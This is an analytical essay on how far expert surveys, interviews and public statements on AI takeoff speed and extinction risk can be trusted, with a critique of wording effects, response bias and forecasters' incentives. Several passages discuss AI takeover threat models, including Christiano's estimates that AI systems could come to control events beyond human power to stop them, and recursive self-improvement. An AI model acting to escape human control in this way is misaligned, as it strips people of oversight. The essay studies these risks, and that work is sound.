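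When these graduates gave a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to give their estimate in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%.

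The follow-up introduced the odds format and the list of examples together, so it doesn't show which was responsible for the different answer, or which answer is better. The examples may have helped people who had no feel for small probabilities, or they may have hinted that the institute expected a tiny number.

Experts may be less easily swayed. An employee of the institute, giving a personal view in the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it had probably influenced the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the AI Impacts surveys, Grace adds that a researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many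 respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be attempts to enter a tiny number.

This is a good argument against a drop of six orders of magnitude, but a weaker one against a smaller error. Someone who writes 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" might settle on 1% after more thought, and the headline figure would be five times too high. The takeoff answers are less exposed to this problem because most medians lie between 20% and 80%, where people have more practice with probabilities.

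### A vote share published as a probability

Wording can also mislead the people who write a survey. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel, in the panel's first wave, three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and collapses years of research into days and weeks, which is close to what people mean by an intelligence explosion. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. That November, the institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panelists rather than a probability.

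Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, noticed that the share of a panel expected to choose "rapid" is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. Similarly, if pollsters expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning is much higher than 55%. Confusing the two could hide very different views of takeoff. One panelist might be sure that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 25% chance of an explosion so obvious that everyone would choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to choose it. Both should answer 25%, though the first sees no chance of an explosion.

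The critics also objected that the institute offered no scenario below "slow". In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. Panelists who expected less than this still had to classify what they expected as slow progress. Another complaint was that the question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so nobody can be sure what the 23% figure measures.

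The institute defended the question by saying that it wants to score its panelists' accuracy, and that since people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, the panel's own later verdict gives it something to score against. Team members added that panelists could take "best matching" to include progress slower than "slow", and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. They also said that this was only one of 18 questions and didn't greatly affect the report's main findings. They still accepted the correction, and by early December 2025 they had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

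The institute asked about the panel's verdict so that forecasts could be scored, but it didn't need to ask for a share of the panel. Probabilities can be scored against the panel's verdict too. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question, for example, asks for the probability that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The answer still combines a view about AI with a view about the panel.

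### Who answered the AI Impacts survey

In 2023 AI Impacts found working email addresses for 18,459 authors, and 15% of them replied to its survey, which took a median of 16 minutes. AI Impacts offered everyone $50 because, in a pilot, a group offered that amount had replied much more often than a group offered nothing.

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. A 15% rate still leaves a lot of room for bias. Of those who replied, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction. The true share among everyone invited would be about 6% if none of the nonrespondents agreed with them, and about 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable,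 but the response rate alone can't rule them out.

AI Impacts checked whether the people who replied to its survey were unusual by comparing public information on 369 of them with the same information on 589 people who had not replied. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. People in Asia also replied slightly less often than average. Respondents who had studied there expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so the lower response rate in Asia would make the overall results look less alarming.

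Seniority, at least as measured by citations, made little difference to opinions about risk. The table shows the share of each group that gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

| Respondents | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 58% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| At least 10 years in their field | 51% |
| At least 20 years in their field | 48% |

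Long experience in the field goes with somewhat less worry, though even among the veterans nearly half gave 5% or more.

People who already worried about AI may also have been more likely to take part. However, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Grace also found that respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

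This last check is the most persuasive, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey to promote their view of it. The comparisons of job, sex and citations are weaker evidence, because two professors of the same age, country and reputation can feel differently about AI risk, and only one of them may reply. Grace concedes that some bias must remain and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the reluctant ones think differently. The checks also concern timelines and risk, and the paper contains no comparable breakdown of the takeoff answers, so researchers with a special interest in intelligence explosions may have raised or lowered those results.

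### The criticism in Scientific American

When the preprint appeared in January 2024, many news outlets reported in their headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers, some of whom AI Impacts had invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of someone who already feared extinction, and he objected to having to assume that HLMI will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism.

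Dietterich's refusal is a small example of response bias. His point about the assumption is right, and it applies to two of the three takeoff questions. A 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up *if HLMI exists* means a lower overall chance for anyone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist. The objection matters less for the extinction figure, because AI Impacts also asked three questions about extinction or similar disempowerment that did not assume HLMI, and the median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%.

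Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey, as she generally does with strangers' requests for more work. She suspected that junior people and people eager to be heard were more likely to respond. Heavily cited authors did reply less often, but their views on risk were much like everyone else's. She also complained that AI Impacts had left out conferences on AI ethics. That is a selection problem, and analyzing replies from other conferences cannot show what AI ethics researchers would have said.

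Scientific American also reported concern that AI Impacts had received funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. In her later reply to critics, she added that funding for such work was easy to find, and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. She argued that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on that and then bias the survey to please a funder.

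This answers an accusation of dishonesty better than it answers the milder worry that people who think extinction is an important question will write surveys about it. AI Impacts also asked about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, and half of the respondents saw questions on everyday risks like these before any mention of extinction. But the newspapers reported the 5%, and often shortened the outcome to "extinction", although the direct questions also included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace counts this combined wording among the survey's real weaknesses, because nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction.

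### Conference authors and summit attendees

Respondents with different backgrounds can give very different estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the conference authors surveyed by AI Impacts, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

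Most of these attendees had presumably concluded that the risk was serious before they chose their work, and the organisers warn that the sample leans that way. But selection may not explain the whole difference. The summit question covered extinction from any cause and had a deadline, while the authors judged the long run on the assumption that HLMI exists. "Permanent human disempowerment" is vague, and one attendee who put extinction below 10% still saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not even make the future bad. More than two years of AI progress also separate the surveys.

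The forecasts of AGI are further apart. The summit's organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and they explained "automate" in almost the same words as AI Impacts had used for occupations. The median attendee gave an even chance of AGI by 2033, while the corresponding year in AI Impacts' survey was 2116. Part of that gap must arise because the summit's definition doesn't require AI to be able to automate the last 10% of jobs, and part must come from events since 2023, but these two differences seem unlikely to explain all 83 years.

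The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a cleaner comparison because all participants estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for general existential risk specialists. The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The gap between AI experts and risk specialists is much less certain because there were only 15 general risk specialists. Reports of what "experts" estimate about extinction risk or takeoff therefore need to say which experts.

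### One survey read in opposite ways

People can also interpret the same survey results differently. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the AAAI when they thought superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, and he published the results under a headline stating that the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

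Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had taken part in Etzioni's survey and chosen "more than 25 years", but he did think superintelligent AI was a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked about threats, and that a danger can be serious without being close, as with climate change. They said the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

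Dafoe and Russell have the stronger argument. Etzioni's survey asked when superintelligence would arrive, so even a high response rate can't show what respondents think about its danger. Dafoe and Russell's alternative headline is hardly better supported, though, because someone who chose "more than 25 years" over "never" may only think superintelligence is more likely than not. In a conciliatory reply, Etzioni agreed that claims about risk should rest on data, but he did not explain how his data supported the original headline.

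People could make the same mistake with takeoff by reading a survey that finds long timelines as evidence that researchers doubt a fast takeoff.

### Findings that survive rewording

Disagreement among experts is the most secure finding, since it appears even among people who read the same wording. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimates that roughly half of the variation in its forecasts comes from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. When asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI discovered, the most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 50% and the least optimistic quarter said 10% or less. Answers on AI Impacts' explosion argument also varied, from "quite unlikely" to "quite likely".

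The finding that many researchers take extreme outcomes seriously also holds up fairly well. Across AI Impacts' four questions on extinction and similar outcomes, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. All four asked for percentages, so they don't test the odds format that changed the public's answers so much. The evidence on takeoff is thinner because AI Impacts never varied the wording of any one takeoff question. But its three takeoff questions describe the event in different ways, and many researchers gave a fast takeoff a real chance on each. Even if better wording halved the 20% median probability of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI, the median would still be 10%.

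Exact dates from these surveys are unreliable. Within a single survey, the forecast for human-level AI ranges from 2040 to 2116 depending on the question. Exact percentages, including those for takeoff speed, are hardly more reliable. The surveys can support the claim that a substantial minority of AI researchers think a fast takeoff is likely and that many others think it is possible, but they can't establish whether the typical researcher's probability is 10%, 20% or 40%.

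## What prominent researchers and company scientists say

Surveys include people who would never have raised the subject themselves, whereas public statements come only from people who chose to speak. Those people also choose their wording and timing, and they need not give a probability. If views among all 18,459 authors whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 matched those of its respondents, more than 5,000 would rate the explosion argument likely and more than 8,000 would rate it unlikely. Either group could supply enough names for many open letters, so a list of eminent signatories shows that serious people hold a view but not how common it is.

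People who make public statements can give their reasons, and some of them know things that most survey respondents don't. But to use a statement as evidence, a listener has to work out what the speaker claims will happen, under what conditions, by when and how confidently. The word "could" doesn't show how confident the speaker is, because someone who gives an event a 2% chance and someone who gives it a 90% chance can both say that it could happen.

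### The paper by 22 authors

Chan and colleagues published their paper on the intelligence explosion on 28 September 2026. The authors include the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek as well as AI researchers. At least five authors have ties to large AI developers. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, Korinek is affiliated with Anthropic as well as his university, and Eric Horvitz works at Microsoft. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that Dawn Song of Berkeley is also Meta's vice president of AI research and that the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

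The paper makes some claims more strongly than others. The authors are fairly confident that AI is "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years", and say full automation in that time "should be taken seriously". They write that preliminary evidence suggests automation "could" set off an intelligence explosion, and in their conclusion that it "might soon" do so. They give no overall probability. Their language is firmest in the recommendations, where they call for policymakers to act "urgently" to get more information from AI companies, develop ways to slow automated research and prepare society for the effects.

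The authors base this urgency on the size of the stakes, so it doesn't imply that they think an explosion is likely, just as people can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

Chan and colleagues also admit in a note that the event they describe is tricky to define precisely, and compressing years into months or less covers a wide range of speeds. Ten years of progress in one month would qualify, but read literally, so would two years in eleven months, which is only a little more than double the usual pace. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in a year by as much as they previously would have in two. That pace nearly meets the loosest reading of the definition. The 22 authors could therefore have agreed on the same sentence with very different speeds in mind.

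The paper's growth model implies a tenfold speed-up, at which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions. The model starts at full automation, whenever that happens, so neither figure is a forecast for a particular date.

People tend to drop such conditions when they repeat someone else's statement. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, a report for the news site Axios, Olson (2026) wrote that, according to the paper, AI models that can automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. Olson correctly adds further down that the authors consider an explosion far from certain, but someone who read only the first few lines would come away with a much stronger claim than the authors made.

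Two of the joint paper's authors, Clark and Pachocki, have made bolder forecasts that do not appear in it. Lermen (2026) quotes Clark as giving a 60% chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and reports Pachocki's prediction of a fully automated research system by 2028. Because 22 people had to accept the paper's text, it is probably more cautious than some of them are, and it may understate what Clark and Pachocki believe. But both forecasts are about the automation of research, which is only the precondition for an intelligence explosion. If Clark gave automation an even chance of setting one off, his 60% would imply about a 30% chance of an explosion by that route.

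### Christiano's numbers

Paul Christiano, who proposed an economic test for takeoff in 2018, heads the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI do what people intend. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he opened by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

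A takeover is different from a takeoff. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. He found it hard to say what "high" meant, but thought a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

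A week later, Christiano gave more exact answers in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where he spoke as a private citizen. He put the risk of a takeover during the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

| Speaker | Claim | Condition | Time span | Strength |
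|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Intelligence explosion | Automation of AI research | "Soon" | "Might" |
| Chan and colleagues | AI progress ten times as fast | Full automation, steady returns, no other bottleneck | About 1.5 years after automation | Result of a model |
| Clark | AI research without humans | None stated | By the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Pachocki | Fully automated research system | None stated | By 2028 | Prediction without a probability |
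| Christiano | Superintelligence | Development does not slow | 1 year | About 1/3 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None stated | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Development as fast as possible | 3 years | About 1/2 |

Christiano's one third assumes that nobody slows down, but his 10% allows for the possibility that somebody does. Dividing the 10% by the one third gives about 30%, but this is not his estimate of how likely superintelligence is to lead to a takeover. It would also be a mistake to quote the coin flip without its condition.

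The superintelligence forecast is the most relevant of these to takeoff speed. If AI had not yet reached roughly human level in all areas in November 2026, superintelligence by November 2027 would mean a takeoff of less than a year. Under Bostrom's scheme, that takeoff would be fast if it took days and moderate if it took months.

This is in tension with Christiano's 2018 argument that a slow takeoff, by his economic test, was more likely than a fast one. He reasoned that before anyone builds AI that can transform the world in a year, someone will have built a slightly worse version that transforms it over several years. His two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because his test measures economic output, which can lag far behind the technology. But the earlier argument suggested that people would have years of visible economic upheaval as a warning. Christiano now sees a one-in-three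 chance of superintelligence within a year, and the world economy is nowhere near doubling every four years.

How much Christiano has changed his mind is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano is describing much the same world as he might have described in 2016. Still, Christiano's chief worry for the very short term, which Mowshowitz quotes, is a feedback loop in which the quality and quantity of research labour rise quickly as AI development becomes more automated.

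A forecaster who has moved towards a view usually deserves more attention than one who has always held it, since something must have persuaded him. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano was persuaded partly by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and partly by METR's findings on Anthropic. Much of this evidence is public, so others can judge it directly without relying on his reaction to it.

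### Researchers who are not worried

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported in October 2026 that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction and considers Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". His strong confidence is about extinction and doesn't show how long he thinks a takeoff would last.

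Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, comes closer to rejecting takeoff itself. He was a professor at Berkeley and now works at Inria, a French public research institute. When Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, suggested that Jordan found the idea of superintelligence absurd, he replied that it was not absurd but "a science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing it in the background, but thinks it does great harm when it dominates public debate. He thinks the alarm comes mainly from young company employees around Silicon Valley, many of them trained in the humanities, who have never built products for real people.

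Jordan gives no condition, time span or probability, and much of his statement is about the people who disagree with him. If he is right about their age and training, that is a reason to discount their opinions, but not Hinton's or Bengio's, and it doesn't address the argument that automated research could speed itself up. The technical case against an intelligence explosion, which rests on diminishing returns and limited computing power, is stronger than either of these interviews suggests.

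### Twenty-five anonymous interviews

Interviews can avoid some of the problems with public statements, because the interviewer chooses the questions and an anonymous participant gains no publicity from the answers. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven were working at leading AI companies and four had left them. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The remaining five came from other technology companies and nonprofits.

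Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly improves itself. Eight came from conference workshops on related topics. The remaining ten came through other participants' recommendations or contacts made at MATS, an AI safety research training programme that also funded the study. The researchers looked for critics as well as supporters, and asked for recommendations of people who might disagree. But all these methods favour people who have already thought about the subject.

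Of the 25 participants, 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify all the other risks. In 17 transcripts, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement.

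Sixteen transcripts also contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so these numbers are not a clear endorsement of a fast takeoff. With only 25 participants, at least 11 must have both ranked automated research among the worst risks and expressed such doubts. One sceptic, a researcher at a leading AI company, objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and thought the change would be "much more gradual".

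The participants also disagreed about how hard it would be to automate AI research. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it through steady improvement. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that only new ideas could remove. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even people can't reliably recognise such ideas in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and the former company researchers were divided.

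Field and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random and that they can't establish a consensus. The first author alone devised the categories for sorting the answers, and nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. For the charts, including the one that shows the split over the path to automation, the team used Claude to classify each transcript. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies whose staff they were studying. A human check on the classifications would have been reassuring, although the use of Claude is not evidence of bias.

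The paper also leaves some points unclear. According to its abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for their own use, but according to the main text, half of the 20 who clearly answered the question expected companies to do so. In one passage two people dismiss recursive self-improvement, while in another all but one accept that it is possible. Besides the definition that mentions exponential growth, the paper includes another that refers to "explosive growth" that goes "beyond our comprehension", and it isn't clear which one each participant had in mind.

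The general pattern probably survives all this. What a listener can't do is turn 20 out of 25 into 80% of AI researchers.

### Why companies and universities disagree

Participants offered several explanations for the divide. The one most favourable to the companies is that their staff use new systems before the public does and have watched several generations of them arrive. A former company researcher stressed the "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", and recalled that earlier arguments against rapid progress had "turned out to be false". If this is the main reason, outsiders should move towards the insiders' view.

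Other participants pointed out that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems will do because they answer to investors. Employees may own shares that rise when investors believe the companies' claims. Selection could produce the same pattern without any exaggeration, since "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies, and their confidence would then have come before their inside knowledge. Once hired, they work among people who regularly discuss the subject, and company leaders encourage these discussions.

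Academics don't depend on investors, but they face other pressures. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which failing to criticise looks like ignorance. A company researcher thought academics might fear for their funding. Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem. So academics who sound doubtful may have found the argument weak, or they may never have considered it.

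If company researchers were knowingly exaggerating, they should be less confident in private. But Field and colleagues' participants were anonymous, and those at the companies still mostly saw a clear path. This counts against deliberate hype, though sincere researchers could still be influenced by their shares and colleagues.

A professor in China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money" and that people there generally think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away. If the professor is right, the profit motive alone can't explain why American companies talk so much about an explosion, since Chinese companies want to make money too. The difference might come from local culture or from the fact that the most advanced systems are American, but one person's impression isn't enough to tell which.

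Someone could measure selection by asking researchers for their forecasts on the day they join a company and again two years later. If they are as confident on the first day as they are later, what they see inside has added little. Former employees are also worth asking, because they know what the companies had when they left and no longer need to please a manager, although some still own shares. Four interviewees who disagree are too few to support a conclusion. Someone could test for fear of ridicule by comparing academics' public and anonymous statements, or by comparing what professors with secure jobs say to what students who still need one say. Many of the 22 authors who warned of an explosion hold university posts, so the subject can no longer be taboo for people with established reputations.

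The best evidence would come from giving outsiders access to the companies' unreleased systems and records. If sceptics came to agree with the staff after seeing them, inside knowledge would be the likely explanation. METR's assessment of Anthropic was a step in this direction, and METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up it found to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. But Anthropic commissioned the work, METR has close ties to the industry, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors, as Salvaggio notes. The assessment also came out in the month Anthropic planned to go public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

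Many people shortened their timelines after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was impatient with them and asked whether they had really needed three people from METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own progress. It was reasonable for anyone who couldn't tell inside knowledge from salesmanship to wait for an outside check, and it would be just as reasonable to want a more independent one.

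### Statements that cost the speaker something

Statements that work against the speaker are usually better evidence, because the speaker has less reason to exaggerate. Christiano is a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, so his call for a pause looks like an example. Constantin reports that Christiano wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Christiano also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is awkward for someone in his position to say. He admitted that few people share his view.

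But his statement would hurt OpenAI more than it would hurt him. Christiano has spent much of his career on AI alignment, and that work will seem more important as more people share his fears. His statement is good evidence that he isn't promoting OpenAI's products, but weaker evidence that he has no stake in the conclusion.

Pachocki and Clark's incentives are harder to judge. The policies they signed up to would burden their own employers. Chan and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside leading AI companies, making those companies report how far they have automated their research, and limiting how fast AI capabilities can grow. But heavy rules can hurt small competitors more than large companies, and warning that one's technology may soon set off an intelligence explosion also advertises its extraordinary power to investors. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026)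 recommends taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become an excuse to entrench American AI companies. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow down every company except a favoured one.

Resigning seems to be a bigger sacrifice than signing a paper. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI threatened humanity's existence. Jordan was unimpressed, and told Cerf that employees who resign like this claim to be giving up money when they already have their stock options, and that they know they will attract attention. How much a particular person gives up depends on how many options they had yet to earn, since employees typically keep the ones they have earned and lose the rest. But keeping the options also adds to the financial risk of a public warning, because anyone who still holds a large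 stake in an AI company stands to lose money if the warning frightens investors.

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun now runs AMI Labs, which is pursuing an alternative to the language models that made OpenAI and Anthropic rich and would benefit if investors decided those companies were overrated. Jordan has no obvious financial stake, but he has since at least 2019 criticised the way people talk about artificial intelligence, and he would have to retract much of that criticism if superintelligence arrived.

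None of this makes anybody wrong, but it suggests listening most closely to people whose opinions are unusual for where they work, such as the company researcher who expects gradual change and the professor who sees no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

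## Who is an expert on takeoff and how well such experts have forecast

An expert on a question is someone who answers questions of that kind correctly more often than most people do. A person with no financial stake or reputation at risk can still be a poor judge of takeoff speed. Degrees, citations and a job at a leading AI company are signs of ability, but they count only if it is the ability needed to forecast takeoff speed. For example, a perfect surgical record doesn't qualify a heart surgeon to predict what the hospital will spend in 2035.

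### Judging experts from outside

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson who can't follow a technical dispute could still choose sensibly between the experts. He named five things to look at: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified third parties think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

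The first four kinds of evidence don't help a layperson much on takeoff. Anyone can follow the reasoning that progress accelerates if r is above 1, but judging whether 1.39 is a sound estimate of r takes training in statistics and economics. Goldman warned that agreement adds nothing when people would have believed the same source whatever it said, and many AI researchers have read the same few models of an intelligence explosion. No university or professional body certifies takeoff forecasters, and some people on both sides have something to gain.

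That leaves track records, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence a layperson has. In his example, people who can't check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens when predicted. Many AI forecasts can be tested in the same way, since anyone can look up whether a system reached a given score by a given date. But nobody has a track record of forecasting takeoff itself, because no takeoff has ever happened.

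### Regular environments and quick feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that a professional's intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of confident professionals, while Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses who made good decisions without being able to explain how. They considered confidence a poor guide, since people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds. They also noted that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others, and may not notice when they cross from one to the other.

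AI researchers often get quick feedback on their guesses about training methods, but they have never had any on their guesses about takeoff. A researcher who guesses that a change to a training method will help can often find out within days, and may do this thousands of times in a career. Guesses about how far AI will advance in two years take two years to check.

Takeoff also draws on at least three fields, and nobody's ordinary work covers all of them.

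| Field | What its specialists practise | Usual wait for feedback | What they would still have to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Judging whether a method will work | Hours to months | How progress responds when the research workforce grows a thousandfold |
| Economics of innovation | Estimating what past research spending produced | Years | Whether the same returns hold when the researchers are software |
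| Forecasting | Putting probabilities on well-defined events | Weeks to a year or so | Whether past frequencies still apply |

A team drawn from all three would be better than any one specialist, but it would have no more experience of takeoffs. A fast takeoff would also break with earlier patterns, so the regularities these specialists have learned might no longer hold. Intuitions about takeoff therefore fail Kahneman and Klein's test, whether a researcher finds an intelligence explosion absurd or feels that one is coming.

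People can sometimes predict an event that has never happened by reasoning from measurements. Before starting the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team measured how many new neutrons each neutron produced in smaller piles of uranium and graphite. The team knew the reaction would sustain itself once that number reached 1, and could predict roughly how large the pile would have to be. Takeoff researchers have a similar equation and threshold, but their estimates of r run from well below 1 to well above it. Until someone narrows that range, knowing the equation does not make anyone an expert on the outcome.

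The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how well experts forecast under conditions this poor. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance, and simple statistical extrapolation beat them. Those who explained most things by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty.

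Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments for US intelligence and found superforecasters, who did much better. But most of their questions resolved within about a year, and he has written that accuracy in his earlier study fell towards chance at around five years. Superforecasters' record therefore doesn't show how well they can forecast takeoff. Tetlock's finding about big ideas doesn't favour either side, because "AI will improve itself explosively" and "AI is just another technology" are both big ideas.

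### The 2022 tournament

The closest thing to a test of AI forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the 38 concerned the abilities of AI systems. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

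| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a probability of 8.6% do happen, so no single row proves that anyone forecast badly. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to explain by luck, but they aren't independent. The same wave of better language models caused all four, so someone who underestimated that one development would have missed on every row.

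The experts came out ahead on AI, but this may not be because they understood it better. The tournament's specialists were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about two climate technologies, and there they were less accurate. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. Specialists may simply tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and AI happened to be a case where the optimistic forecasts were closer. We can't tell whether this explanation is right from two climate questions and four related AI questions. But because it could be, the AI experts' lead in 2022 is weak evidence that they'll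 be closer to the truth about takeoff.

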